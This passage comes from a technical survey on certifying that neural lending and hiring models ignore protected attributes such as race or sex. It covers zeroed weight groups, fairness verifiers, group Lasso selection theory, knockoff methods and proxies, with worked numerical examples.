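A hidden unit can also be dead, which means it outputs zero for every possible applicant. If A is 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(A − 5) receives −5 or −4, so it always outputs zero. This depends on how A is coded. If the lender recoded A as 0 and 100, the unit would output 95 for the second group.

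A network can also ignore race with nonzero weights if race is one-hot coded. Suppose the columns for all four race categories have a weight of 0.7 in some hidden unit. These columns always add up to 1, so race adds 0.7 to the unit's sum for everyone, just as a bias would. If the four weights are equal within each hidden unit, the network ignores race. An auditor can check this almost as easily as checking for zeros.

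The zero test is therefore sound but incomplete: every network that passes it ignores A, but some networks that ignore A fail it.

Training with the group Lasso discourages such useless weights. In each of these examples, we could gradually shrink the weights on A to zero without changing any prediction, as long as we moved the shared 0.7 into the bias. The penalty would fall throughout, so if the biases carry no penalty, none of these networks is at a local minimum of the penalized training loss. An auditor is more likely to find such weights in a network trained without the penalty.

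### Bounding the effect of small weights

When the protected attribute changes from a to a′, the first-layer sums change by W_A(a − a′). Let L be a number that limits how much the rest of the network amplifies such a change, so that moving the sums by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. Then

|f(a, x) − f(a′, x)| ≤ L × ‖W_A(a − a′)‖

for every x. If W_A is zero, the right-hand side is zero, which is the earlier proof again.

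One simple way to find a valid L is to calculate the largest factor by which each later layer's weights can lengthen a vector, then multiply these factors together. This works because ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so only the weights can amplify a change.

In the earlier version of the three-input network where sex has a weight of 0.4 in the first hidden unit, the next layer computes h₁ − 2h₂, which can amplify a change by at most √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. The last layer multiplies by 0.5, so L is about 1.12. Changing sex from 0 to 1 moves the first-layer sums by (0.4, 0), which has length 0.4, so the score can change by at most 0.45. The largest actual change is 0.2. The bound is more than twice as large because it allows for a change in both hidden units, while sex affects only one.

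Unlike the size of the weights, this bound accounts for scaling symmetry. In the rescaled network, the weight on sex is only 0.0004, but L is about 1,118, so the bound is still 0.45.

A bound on the score can also certify some decisions. If the lender approves scores above 0.5 and the bound is 0.01, sex cannot change the decision for anyone scoring below 0.49 or above 0.51. A bound of 0.45 certifies approvals only for scores above 0.95.

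In deep networks, this method often gives a bound too loose to help. Suppose changing A moves the first-layer sums by 0.001, but each of four later layers can amplify a change by a factor of 5. Then L is 625 and the bound is 0.625, which is nearly useless for a score between 0 and 1. The true effect may be far smaller, because the calculation assumes every layer receives the change it amplifies most.

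### Searching for a counterexample

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in some range. For a yes-or-no attribute A, it searches for an x on which f(0, x) and f(1, x) lead to different decisions. If it proves that no such x exists, the network's decisions do not depend on A.

*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) sets up this search by placing two copies of the network side by side. The copies receive the same values for all inputs except A, and an added output shows whether their decisions differ. A standard verifier can then look for inputs that make this output positive.

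The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, each of which can be on or off. Once we fix the state of every unit, the network is a linear formula and the search is easy. But n units have 2ⁿ possible combinations of states. The toy credit network of Urban and colleagues has four hidden units, which give 16 combinations, and a network with 100 units has about 10³⁰. Many combinations correspond to no possible input, but the verifier still has to rule them out. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. Testing every possible application is also impractical, since one of the credit networks tested in *FairQuant* has more than 435 trillion possible inputs.

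Many verifiers therefore calculate ranges instead of exact values. They start with a range for each input and work out the lowest and highest value each unit could take, layer by layer. This is fast, but it loses track of how the units depend on one another. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two hidden units that can each reach 14. The range calculation puts the network's lowest output at −1.8, which would require both units to reach 14 at once. No input does that, and the network's actual lowest output is −0.6.

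If the ranges are too wide to settle the question, a verifier can split the inputs into smaller regions and try again. *FairQuant* gives the example of a network that makes hiring decisions from gender, an interview score from 1 to 5 and zero to five years of experience. A positive output means an offer. For all applicants together, the calculated range is −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both ranges include positive and negative values, so they don't show whether gender can change a decision. For interview scores of 4 and 5 alone, the ranges are 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men. Everyone in this region therefore gets an offer, and the method certifies the region, which contains 12 of the 30 combinations of interview score and experience.

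In this region, gender changes the output but not the decision. With an interview score of 5 and five years of experience, the output is 2.2 for a woman and 1.6 for a man. To certify the output too, a verifier has to compare the outputs directly. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a version of the search that checks whether the two copies' outputs can differ by more than a chosen tolerance. A zeroed group proves the strictest case, a tolerance of zero.

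### What verifiers have certified

Urban and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their tool splits the input space until only a few units in each region could be either on or off, then works out exactly which inputs in the region lead to each decision. On the toy credit network, with a limit on how finely it could split, the tool proved that age never affects the decision for requests up to 0.5. It found that age can change the decision for requests between 0.54 and 0.75, and it did not analyze requests above 0.75.

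They also tested the tool on networks trained on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. With 20 hidden units, it analyzed 99.9% of the input space in about an hour and a half on a 12-core machine. With 80 units it covered 61% in over 10 hours, and with 320 units it covered 24% in nearly as long. With 1,280 units it ran out of time after 13 hours. But when they restricted the question to white, single, blue-collar workers in private employment aged 53 or younger, the tool certified 99.9% of that region in about seven minutes, even for the largest network. They conclude that the size of the region matters more than the size of the network. However, the region was only 0.009% of the input space, so the result doesn't cover most people.

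Another of their experiments shows why a network may need checking even if its training data look fair. They altered a German credit dataset so that people who differed only in age always had the same outcome, then trained small networks on it and analyzed the whole input space. In the median network, age could still change the decision for about 7% of possible applications for loans above €1,000.

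*FairQuant* reports results for 32 networks trained on four datasets. It found a counterexample in every one, so it could not certify any of them for all inputs. Instead it gives the percentage of the input space that it proved fair:

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Certified share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | Age | 84–96% |
| German credit | Age | 33–99.8% |
| Census income | Gender | 19–91% |
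| COMPAS (reoffending) | Race | 97–98% |

The method took at most eight minutes per network and usually much less. The largest network had 10,000 hidden units but only six inputs. The method decided its entire input space in 101 seconds, certifying 97.6% as fair and proving 2.4% unfair. A census network with 200 units but 13 inputs took the full eight minutes, and 75% of its input space remained undecided.

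By default, these percentages are shares of all possible input combinations, not of real applicants. Each combination counts equally, even if hardly anyone has it. A network with 98% of its inputs certified could still treat many people differently by race if real applicants were concentrated in the other 2%. An auditor could weight the inputs by how common they are, but the result would then depend on the population, unlike a certificate for all inputs.

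Khedr and Shoukry instead divide the input space by its categorical inputs, such as occupation and marital status, and certify a part only if it contains no counterexample. With ordinary training on the census data, only 1.8% of the parts were certified. Adding a term to the training loss that penalizes large differences between people's scores raised the certified share to 97.9% and lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.3%. On the COMPAS data, the certified share rose from 47% to 100%, so the proof covers every input in the specified range, and accuracy fell from 68.3% to 65.1%. These networks had only two hidden layers of 20 units each.

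A network can also reach 100% by giving everyone the same decision. Khedr and Shoukry therefore report how often each network gives a positive decision. On the COMPAS data, this rate rose from 62% to 66%.

They also prove that a network is fair if their bound on score differences reaches zero during training. But as written, the bound covers every pair of people, not only pairs who differ in A. It could reach zero only if everyone received the same score, so the certificate for a useful network has to come from the verifier.

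### Training or repairing a network to be fair

Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, try to avoid verifying the finished network. They point out that Fairify, an earlier verifier, certified none of 25 commonly used classifiers, finding counterexamples in 19 and reaching no answer on the other six. Their method starts from a network with tiny random weights, which is easier to verify. Fairify certified one such network for each of six datasets, in 2 to 38 minutes. During training, the method randomly changes the protected attribute in the records, with a probability chosen so that the updates do not favor any group on average.

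Zhang and Sun say that this guarantees fairness for all inputs, but their proof does not show this for the trained network. The proof covers the expected update, while a real update uses a limited sample and can differ from the average. It also uses a linear approximation of the network's response to each update, which is accurate only for small steps. Small errors could build up over thousands of steps and change decisions close to the threshold.

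In their tests on the trained networks, changing the protected attribute never changed a decision on the test records. Accuracy on the census data was 83.2%, compared with 83.3% for ordinary training, but on the COMPAS data it fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. Training took 2% longer, and the method ran on a network with 8.4 million parameters. However, a regulator who receives one of these networks has no proof to check, because the guarantee is about the training procedure, like the statistical guarantees for the group Lasso.

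Ma and colleagues instead repair a network after training. They pick 100 training records and use a solver to find a small change to the last layer that makes each record's decision the same for every value of the protected attribute. The proof covers only these records and, in some versions, other applicants close to them. Across the full datasets, they measured an average drop of about 96% in the number of records on which the attribute could change the decision.

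If the lender is free to change the network, it is much simpler to enter the same value of A for everyone. This is equivalent to adding that value's contribution to the biases and setting W_A to zero. In the three-input network, fixing sex at 0 leaves the scores of applicants with sex 0 unchanged, while the applicant who scored 0.9 with sex 1 now scores 0.7. Functional independence holds for all inputs without a verifier, but the lender has to measure the accuracy again. Zhang and Sun do not compare their method with this option or with deleting the column before training.

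### Certificates for one applicant

Some tools certify one person's decision at a time. *NNV3* (2026) reports that, on census data, it verified the decisions for 87–89% of the people tested when only the protected attribute could change, taking less than 0.8 seconds each. If the attribute has only a few possible values, running the network once with each value answers the same question. Verification is more useful when the other inputs can vary too, because there are too many combinations to try.

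*FairProof* gives each applicant a distance within which their other inputs can change without the protected attribute affecting the decision. The cryptography that keeps the weights secret makes this slow. Generating a certificate for an applicant in the German credit dataset took about 1.2 minutes on average, for networks with at most ten hidden units.

Verification of this local kind now works on much larger networks. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) calculates output ranges for an image-recognition network with 13.6 million units. Its experiments test whether small changes to an image can alter its classification, not whether a decision depends on a protected attribute. Faster range calculations should still help fairness verifiers, which repeat them for every region they split off. The main difficulty remains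 that the number of regions can grow very quickly with the number of inputs.

### Comparing the methods with a zero

| Method | What stays the same when A changes | Inputs covered | Hidden units tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading W_A = 0 | Score and decision | All | Any number | Reading the weights |
| Urban and colleagues | Decision | All or a chosen region, often in part | 10 to 1,280 | Minutes to over 13 hours |
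| Khedr and Shoukry | Decision | A percentage of the parts, 100% on COMPAS | 40 to 60 | About 2 to 3 points of accuracy |
| *FairQuant* | Decision | A percentage of all inputs | Up to 10,000 | Up to 8 minutes |
| Zhang and Sun | Decision, without a proof for the trained network | Test records | Up to about 6,000 | 2% more training time |
| *FairProof* | Decision | One applicant and close neighbors | 6 to 10 | About a minute per applicant |

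An auditor who cannot change the network may have to use a verifier. A lender may also want one if it has a legitimate reason to use A in some cases. For example, a lender allowed to consider age could use a verifier to show that age affects decisions only on large loans. Zeroing the group would not work here because it would remove age from every decision.

Verifiers can also test a broader idea of fairness, that people who are nearly alike should get the same decision. A zeroed group does not guarantee this, because a network that ignores sex can still put a man and a woman whose incomes differ by one dollar on opposite sides of the threshold. Khedr and Shoukry test a version of this property in which the protected attribute can change and numerical inputs can differ slightly.

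But this property is too strict to require for every applicant. If any two people whose incomes differ by up to $100 must get the same decision, then someone earning $30,000 must be treated like someone earning $30,100, who must be treated like someone earning $30,200, and so on. The network could then not use income at all.

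## Do the selection guarantees survive in deep networks?

A zeroed group proves that a network ignores race, regardless of how the weights became zero. A lender may also want to claim that training dropped race because race does not help predict repayment once the other inputs are known. In a linear model, the adaptive group Lasso supports that claim given enough data. Researchers have proved a similar result for deep networks, but under assumptions that exclude ReLU networks and binary attributes.

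### Many weight settings, one function

Bach's proofs for linear models start from a single best list of weights, w, which the fitted weights approach as the data grow. A network usually has no such list, because many different weight settings give the same function. Take a network with two hidden units:

f = tanh(income) − tanh(debt).

Swapping two hidden units, along with their output weights, changes a network's list of weights but not its predictions. Flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit also leaves the predictions unchanged, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, rely on an earlier theorem that these are the only weight changes that preserve the predictions of a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant units. A network with 10 hidden units still has 2¹⁰ × 10!,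 or about 3.7 billion, equivalent weight settings.

The same example shows why the loss is not bowl-shaped. If it were, the point halfway between two best solutions would also be a best solution. The network halfway between the one above and its swapped version has two hidden units that both compute tanh((income + debt)/2), and both output weights are zero, so it predicts zero for everyone.

Another problem is that when a network has spare units, minimizing the loss alone doesn't require the weights on an irrelevant input to be zero. Suppose race is irrelevant and we add a third hidden unit, tanh(5 × race), with an output weight of zero. The predictions stay the same, so the larger network fits as well as any network can, but its first-layer weights on race are not zero.

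In that paper, Dinh and Ho proved that the adaptive group Lasso is selection consistent for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, assuming that the true network has no redundant units and that the trained network is the same size. Later in 2020, they extended the result to deep networks, which may have more units than the true function needs.

### Dinh and Ho's theorem

In this theorem, the outcome is the output of a network with unknown true weights, plus random noise. The modeler trains a network with the same architecture twice, first with the group Lasso and then with the adaptive group Lasso. The proof must show that irrelevant inputs get weights of exactly zero and that relevant inputs do not.

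It starts with the set of all optimal networks, meaning every weight setting with the lowest possible expected loss. Dinh and Ho show that all of these compute the true function. This has two consequences:

- The weights on a relevant input have at least some fixed positive length in every optimal network. If their length could get arbitrarily close to zero, some optimal network would have weights of exactly zero on that input, and it could not compute a function that depends on it.
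- If we take any optimal network and set its weights on the irrelevant inputs to zero, the result is still optimal. The function does not depend on those inputs, so replacing their values with zero changes nothing.

The second fact deals with the spare unit above. The network with tanh(5 × race) and the version without race are both optimal, but the version without race has a lower group Lasso penalty.

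The next step has to show that a network with a nearly optimal loss has weights close to some optimal network. In linear regression this follows from the curvature of the bowl. For networks, Dinh and Ho use the Łojasiewicz inequality, a theorem about analytic functions, which are functions that equal their own power series near every point. It gives

expected loss − lowest expected loss ≥ c × (distance to the nearest optimal network)^ν

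for some positive constants c and ν. For example, the function (x − y)² is zero all along the line x = y. No single point on the line is the minimum, but the function's value at any other point is exactly twice the squared distance to the line, so ν = 2. For (x − y)⁴ the exponent is 4, because the valley is flatter. A function that is not analytic can be so flat near its minimum that no exponent works.

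The first fit uses a penalty strength λ proportional to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records. As n grows, λ falls and the fitted network's loss approaches the lowest possible value, so by the inequality its weights approach the set of optimal networks. The penalty then determines which of those networks the fit approaches. If the weights on an irrelevant input stayed at a length of 0.1, setting them to zero would lower the penalty by 0.1λ. This could raise the training loss through sampling error, but by an amount at most of order log n/√n, which falls faster than λ. The weights on irrelevant inputs therefore tend to zero.

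The weights on irrelevant inputs may shrink toward zero slowly. One term in Dinh and Ho's bound on these weights is a constant times log n/n^(1/4), where n is the number of records. That ratio is 0.75 for 40,000 records and 0.44 for a million. Other terms depend on ν, which nobody knows in practice. The theorem also doesn't show that the weights reach zero in the first fit.

The second fit sets the weights on irrelevant inputs to exactly zero. Suppose the first fit leaves weights of length 0.01 on race and length 1 on income. If the adaptive penalty divides by the square of the length, the multipliers are 10,000 and 1. With a penalty strength of 0.005, each unit of length adds 50 to the penalty for race and 0.005 for income. Because the inputs and weights are bounded, there is a maximum rate at which the training loss can fall as the race weights move away from zero. Once the penalty per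 unit of length exceeds that rate, zero is the best value for the race weights. As in a linear model, the multiplier for an irrelevant input grows without limit, so its penalty eventually exceeds the maximum rate, while the penalty on a relevant input shrinks to zero.

The theorem has no counterpart to the irrepresentable condition, so it allows strong correlations between relevant and irrelevant inputs.

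### What the theorem assumes

The guarantees assume that the chosen architecture can reproduce the true function exactly. Luo and Halabi criticize this assumption. When it fails, a network can rely on an irrelevant input. Suppose the outcome is X², where X is symmetric around zero, and another input, Z, equals X² plus a little noise. Z is irrelevant once X is known. But the output of a network with a single tanh unit can only rise or only fall as X increases, so the network predicts better by using Z. A larger network would correct this mistake, but more data would not.

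The theorem requires analytic activation functions, such as tanh. This excludes ReLU, which has a corner at zero, and therefore most of the networks discussed so far. The theorem also covers only regression with squared error, so it does not apply to a network that predicts default or repayment with the usual classification loss. Dinh and Ho leave other activation functions and classification to future work.

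The inputs must have a positive, continuous probability density, which means they vary continuously and every combination of values in some region can occur. Yes-or-no attributes and one-hot columns for race have no such density. The proof needs this assumption because two networks that agree on the data might otherwise differ elsewhere. Suppose the lender codes A as −1 or 1 and an optimal network contains the term tanh(A + 1) − tanh(A − 1). The term is about 0.96 for both values of A, so it acts as a constant. But setting both weights on A to zero changes it to about 1.52, and the network is no longer optimal. If the lender codes A as 0 or 1, setting the weights to zero has the same effect as setting A to 0, which occurs in the data. The argument then still works if both values of A can occur with every combination of the other inputs. So the theorem may extend to binary attributes, but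 Dinh and Ho do not extend it.

The density assumption also rules out exact proxies. If a second column always determines A, a network can make the same predictions from either one, and the data cannot show which is relevant. In their earlier paper, Dinh and Ho call the selection problem ill-defined when networks that use different inputs compute the same function.

The selection guarantees require the number of inputs and the size of the network to stay fixed as the data grow. This condition suits a lender with 300 inputs better than a geneticist with more genes than patients.

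Finally, both fits must reach the global minimum of the penalized loss. Training algorithms generally reach a stationary point, where the loss may be much higher. This assumption is the hardest to defend, since there is usually no way to check it for a deep network.

### How often the adaptive fit is right

Dinh and Ho tested the method on 100 simulated datasets of 5,000 records each. Each record had 50 inputs, 10 of them relevant, and a network with three hidden layers of 20 units generated the outcomes. They trained networks of the same shape with proximal steps.

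The adaptive group Lasso selected exactly the right inputs in 63 of the 100 runs, while the plain group Lasso never did. In 99 runs, the plain version kept all 10 relevant inputs but also kept irrelevant ones. In the other run, both methods dropped every input. The adaptive version was good at dropping irrelevant inputs but sometimes dropped relevant ones too.

These conditions were favorable, since the true function was a network of the right shape. The results also depend on λ, which Dinh and Ho chose by comparing average errors on test data. A larger λ might have removed more irrelevant inputs. They say the simulations hint at a weakness of the plain group Lasso in networks, but they do not prove that it is inconsistent.

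They had found the same weakness in an earlier paper, on a much easier problem with five inputs and 1,000 records. The plain group Lasso failed to identify the two irrelevant inputs when the outcomes contained any noise. In that experiment they trained with Adam and removed groups shorter than 0.001, so the optimizer may have contributed to the failure. The later experiment used proximal steps, and the plain group Lasso still kept too many inputs.

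### Weights that shrink without reaching zero

Feng and Simon study a single fit with the sparse group Lasso, and they allow many more inputs than records. Let p be the number of inputs and s the number of relevant ones. For a network of fixed size, and leaving out some logarithmic factors, they prove that

- the expected loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a constant times s^(5/2) × log p / n
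- the absolute values of the weights on all the irrelevant inputs add up to at most a constant times s^(5/2) × √(log p) / √n.

Quadrupling the number of records would therefore halve the bound on the irrelevant weights. Raising the number of inputs from 300 to 30,000 would increase the bound by about a third, but doubling the number of relevant inputs would multiply it by about 5.7, other things being equal.

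This guarantee limits the size of the weights on irrelevant inputs, but a network can satisfy it with small nonzero weights on every one of them. In one of Feng and Simon's simulations, with 2,000 records and 50 inputs, the fitted network kept 43 inputs although only six were relevant.

The proof again assumes tanh or sigmoid units and the best possible fit, and Feng and Simon acknowledge that this leaves a gap between the theory and their training algorithm. It also requires the expected loss to curve upward in every direction that involves the relevant inputs or the later layers. Dinh and Ho point out that a network with spare units violates this condition, because changing a spare unit's weights may not affect the loss.

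Feng and Simon tested the rates in a simulation where the true function was a network with four hidden units. They estimated how quickly the excess loss and the irrelevant weights fell as the number of records grew. The estimated exponents were 1.03 and 0.58, close to the predicted 1 and 0.5, though the weights followed the pattern only from about 400 records on. The predicted dependence on network size did not appear, as neither the excess loss nor the irrelevant weights grew noticeably in networks with up to 16 hidden units.

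### An interaction that training can miss

We saw earlier that a linear model drops both race and another input X if X raises the outcome in one racial group and lowers it equally in the other. A network can represent this interaction but may not learn it during training.

Suppose the outcome is Y = X × A, where X and A are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Knowing both inputs gives a perfect prediction, but knowing only one doesn't help. If a network's weights on both inputs are zero, it computes the same thing for every applicant, so the sensitivity of its output to any given hidden unit is also the same for every applicant. The gradient for A's weights is then proportional to the covariance between A and Y, which is zero. The same is true for X.

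Both gradients are zero, so both groups satisfy the condition for staying at zero, however small the penalty is. If the activation function is smooth, zero is a local minimum, because moving the weights a small distance t raises the penalty in proportion to t but can lower the loss at most in proportion to t².

We can calculate this exactly for a network with one hidden unit that squares its sum. Let the weights on X and A both be t, let the output weight be ½, and subtract a constant of t². The output is

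½(tX + tA)² − t² = t² × X × A,

which is exactly right at t = 1. With half the average squared error as the loss, the total is

½(1 − t²)² + 2λt.

At λ = 0.1, the total is 0.5 at t = 0. It rises to 0.51 at t = 0.1, returns to 0.5 at about t = 0.2, and then falls to about 0.19 near t = 0.95. Training that starts with both weights at 0.05 moves them to zero, while training that starts with both at 0.3 reaches the much better solution. An auditor can certify that the network trained from 0.05 ignores A, even though A matters as much as any input could.

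Dinh and Ho's theorem does not apply to these binary inputs, but the same thing can happen with continuous ones. The theorem still holds in that case, because it concerns the best fit and training has stopped at a worse one. An adaptive second fit would not help, since a group that is zero after the first fit gets an infinite penalty multiplier and stays at zero.

Once the network uses X with weight s, and while the weight on A is still zero, the gradient for A has length s in this example, so A enters the model when s exceeds λ. The order in which inputs enter therefore matters, and Luo and Halabi observed this in practice. They started from a network with no inputs and lowered λ step by step, as is usual for linear models. The network kept the same small set of inputs until λ was very low, then jumped to using all of them. They recommend starting with every input connected and raising λ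 instead, which is also how LassoNet works.

Their test function was

log(|X₁| + 0.1) + X₁X₂ + X₂ + exp(X₃ + X₄),

with independent, normally distributed inputs. X₁ has zero covariance with this outcome, so a network with no inputs has no initial slope toward using it. A lender who wants a zero on race to count as evidence should at least start with race connected, and repeat the training from several sets of random weights.

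### Concave penalties and the choice of λ

Luo and Halabi used this function to compare the group Lasso with the concave penalties they recommend, simulating each setting 200 times. The table gives the results for predicting a continuous outcome from 500 records, with four relevant inputs in each case. The concave penalty in the table is the minimax concave penalty described earlier.

| Inputs | Penalty | Irrelevant inputs kept | Relevant inputs dropped | Average number kept |
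|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Group Lasso | 96.0% | 0.6% | 19.3 |
| 20 | Concave | 2.1% | 4.2% | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | Group Lasso | 24.3% | 29.2% | 245 |
| 1,000 | Concave | 0.0% | 5.8% | 4.1 |

With 20 inputs, the group Lasso zeroed very few of them. It dropped fewer relevant inputs than the concave penalty, but a larger share of its zeros were mistakes. On average, it zeroed about 0.66 inputs per run, of which 0.024 were relevant, so about one zero in 28 was a mistake. The concave penalty zeroed about 15.8 inputs per run, of which 0.17 were relevant, or about one in 94.

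The way Luo and Halabi chose λ explains much of the difference. They held out a fifth of the training data and picked the λ that gave the best predictions on it. For the group Lasso, the λ that gives the best predictions is often too small to remove useless inputs, as in linear models. A concave penalty shrinks the useful weights less, which allows a larger λ. The 96% therefore applies to the group Lasso tuned for prediction, and a lender who chose a larger λ would keep fewer inputs.

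Concave penalties were less reliable for yes-or-no outcomes. With 1,000 inputs and 500 records, one of them dropped 16.2% of the relevant inputs. Many lending models predict such outcomes, so zeroed weights in those models would be weaker evidence that an input is irrelevant.

The published version of the paper (2025) adds a theoretical analysis, in which Luo and Halabi establish finite-sample guarantees for selection consistency and prediction accuracy.

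### When several inputs would do equally well

Accurate prediction is weak evidence that a network has selected the right inputs. Luo and Halabi also predicted the survival of 631 men with prostate cancer from 635 clinical and genetic variables. The group Lasso used more variables than the two concave penalties, but all three methods predicted survival about equally well.

Strong correlations make this worse. Suppose the true rule gives A a weight of 0.5, and a proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with A, both with variance 1. Replacing A with the proxy raises half the average squared error by only 0.0025. With 500 records and noise of variance 1, the sampling error in that difference is about 0.003, so the proxy would fit better than A in roughly one sample in five.

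Statisticians call the existence of many equally accurate models the Rashomon effect. Zou and Tian argue that when several proxies explain the outcome equally well, the penalty strength determines which one a network selects, so the choice is partly arbitrary. Training several networks from different random starts and averaging them does not remove this arbitrariness, because all the networks use the same penalty. In Zou and Tian's experiments, averaging gave small and inconsistent gains.

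This means that the weights on a protected attribute such as race could all be zero at one λ and nonzero at another, with almost no change in accuracy. Each zero would still certify that its own network ignores race, but a zero that appears at only one λ is weak evidence about borrowers.

### Knockoffs

Zou and Tian's method, GRIP2, deals with this by combining many penalty settings and comparing every input with a fake one, called a knockoff. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other inputs as the original. More precisely, swapping any set of inputs with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the inputs, real and fake, unchanged. Knockoffs must also carry no information about the outcome beyond what the real inputs provide.

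The modeler trains a network on the real inputs and the knockoffs together, and scores each input by subtracting its knockoff's importance from its own. If an input is irrelevant, the network cannot systematically distinguish it from its knockoff, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many irrelevant inputs have large positive scores.

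The standard rule selects every input with a score of at least t, where t is the smallest cutoff for which

(1 + number of scores of −t or less) / (number of scores of t or more)

is at most the target false discovery rate. With 30 scores above the cutoff and two below its negative, the ratio is 3/30, which meets a target of 10%. This rule controls the false discovery rate at any sample size, and it doesn't require training to find the best solution. But because of the 1 in the numerator, a target of 10% requires at least 10 selected inputs. If only eight inputs mattered, the rule could easily select none, and the absence of race from the list would mean nothing.

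To measure importance, GRIP2 penalizes the first layer by

λ × (sum of ‖w_j‖^a),

where a = 1 gives the group Lasso and smaller values give concave penalties. Every 25 or 50 training steps, the method draws new random values of λ and a, and it records the length of each input's weights just before each change. An input's importance is its average length over the whole run. An input that matters should keep long weights under most settings, while a proxy should do so only under some.

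Zou and Tian tested GRIP2 on HIV drug resistance data, where the inputs are mutations of the virus and virologists have listed the ones that become more common under treatment. With a target of 5% false selections, GRIP2 found 22.2% of the listed mutations on average over seven drugs, and 4.3% of its selections were false. A linear method based on the Lasso found 19.1%, and DeepPINK, an earlier neural method, selected nothing. On average, two GRIP2 runs on the same drug shared 53% of the mutations selected in either run.

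GRIP2 thus missed more than three-quarters of the listed mutations while meeting its target. If such a method did not select race, a lender could not treat that as evidence that race is irrelevant. Zou and Tian also say that their method cannot determine which of several nearly interchangeable inputs matters. They add that it needs good knockoffs, which are hard to construct when the distribution of the inputs is complex and unknown.

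Liao, Shi and Xie (2026) combine knockoffs with the ordinary Lasso in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*. They retrain the network at many penalty strengths λ and record the largest λ at which each first-layer weight is still nonzero. They then add up these values for each input and compare the total with its knockoff's. This uses the whole range of λ instead of one arbitrary value, but they acknowledge that the repeated training can take a lot of computation.

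### Selection from slopes and curvature

Knockoffs require the modeler to know or estimate how the inputs are distributed. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2025) avoids knockoffs by training two networks on separate halves of the data. For each network and each input, the method adds up the slope of the output with respect to that input over all the records. If the input is irrelevant, the two totals are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign. If it is relevant, they should usually have the same sign. An input gets a positive score when the signs match and a negative one when they don't. The size of the score depends on the sizes of the totals. The method then uses the negative scores to set a cutoff, much as knockoffs do.

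The guarantee covers ReLU networks of any depth and width, as long as the first layer is fully connected. It holds after any number of training steps fixed in advance, so training does not have to find the best solution or even converge. The theorems of Dinh and Ho and of Feng and Simon assume that training finds the best solution, which is their least realistic assumption.

However, the assumptions about the data are much stronger. The inputs must have the same distribution after any rotation that leaves the directions relevant to the outcome unchanged. Independent normal inputs with equal variances satisfy this, but discrete inputs and many forms of correlation do not. The guarantee limits false selections only as the number of inputs grows to infinity, with a substantial share of them relevant. Sawaya gives no guarantee about how many relevant inputs the method misses.

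In simulations with 500 normal inputs, half of them relevant, the target false discovery rate was 10%. With 2,000 records, a standard feed-forward network had a false discovery rate of 7.5% and found 83% of the relevant inputs. With 500 records, the false discovery rate was still below the target, at 8.7%, but the network found only 3.1% of the relevant inputs.

Adding up slopes can also hide an input completely, because positive and negative slopes can cancel. Sawaya gives the example of a function symmetric around zero. The same problem arises with the interaction Y = X × A, whose slope with respect to A is X. Since X averages to zero, the method would tend to miss A even if the network had learned the rule perfectly.

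Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, use curvature instead of slopes, and they select inputs without training a network at all. Their method relies on Stein's formula, which expresses the average curvature of an unknown function as an average over the data. If the inputs are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the method builds a table with one row and one column for each input:

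- The entry for two different inputs is the average of Y × x_i × x_j.
- The entry for an input with itself is the average of Y × (x_i² − 1).

The table's rows and columns for irrelevant inputs are zero apart from sampling error. The method finds the table's main eigenvectors, the directions in which the function curves most, and selects the inputs with large enough entries in them.

For Y = X × A with such inputs, the entry for X and A is the average of X² × A², which is 1, so the method detects the interaction that Sawaya's would miss. But for Y = X − A, every entry in the table is zero, because the function is linear and so has no curvature. Sawaya's method handles this rule easily, since the slopes are 1 and −1 for everyone. Du and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the true function has some average curvature in every direction that matters. A lender can't check this assumption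 without already knowing a good deal about the function.

Under this and other conditions, they prove selection consistency for ReLU networks and for a broad class of other functions, so the true function does not have to be a network. The number of records must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of inputs, which for 300 inputs means 90,000 times an unspecified constant. A preliminary screening step reduces this to the order of s × log p, where s is again the number of relevant inputs and p the total. The method also needs the probability density of the inputs, or a good estimate of it, so it doesn't directly apply to a binary attribute.

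| Source | What the guarantee covers | Required inputs | Must training find the best solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinh and Ho | Exactly the right inputs, as records increase | Continuous, no exact proxies | Yes, in both fits |
| Feng and Simon | Small weights on irrelevant inputs | Continuous and bounded | Yes |
| Zou and Tian | Few false selections, at any sample size | Known distribution, possibly discrete | No |
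| Sawaya | Few false selections, as inputs increase | Continuous, nearly free of correlation patterns | No |
| Du and colleagues | Exactly the right inputs, as records increase | Known or estimated density | No training needed |

For sex or race, only the knockoff guarantee applies as stated, and it limits the selection of irrelevant inputs, whereas someone relying on a zero needs a limit on missing relevant ones. The last three methods in the table produce a list of inputs rather than a network with zeroed groups, so a lender using one of them would have to train a new network on the selected inputs.

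## Where does the information in a zeroed input go?

Whatever method a lender uses to remove race, the network still predicts repayment from the remaining inputs, which usually contain some information about race. During training, the network can learn to use that information in place of the missing input. Removing race therefore changes the predictions less when the remaining inputs reveal it more precisely.

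### A linear model shifts weight to the proxy

A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, from which one can wholly or partly infer the protected attribute. Suppose A is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the proxy is X = A + U, where U is independent of A and has variance 1. The outcome is

Y = 2A + X + noise.

X is 2 higher on average in the group with A = 1, and A itself adds another 4, so the groups' average outcomes differ by 6. A least-squares fit on both inputs finds the right coefficients, and its average predictions for the two groups also differ by 6.

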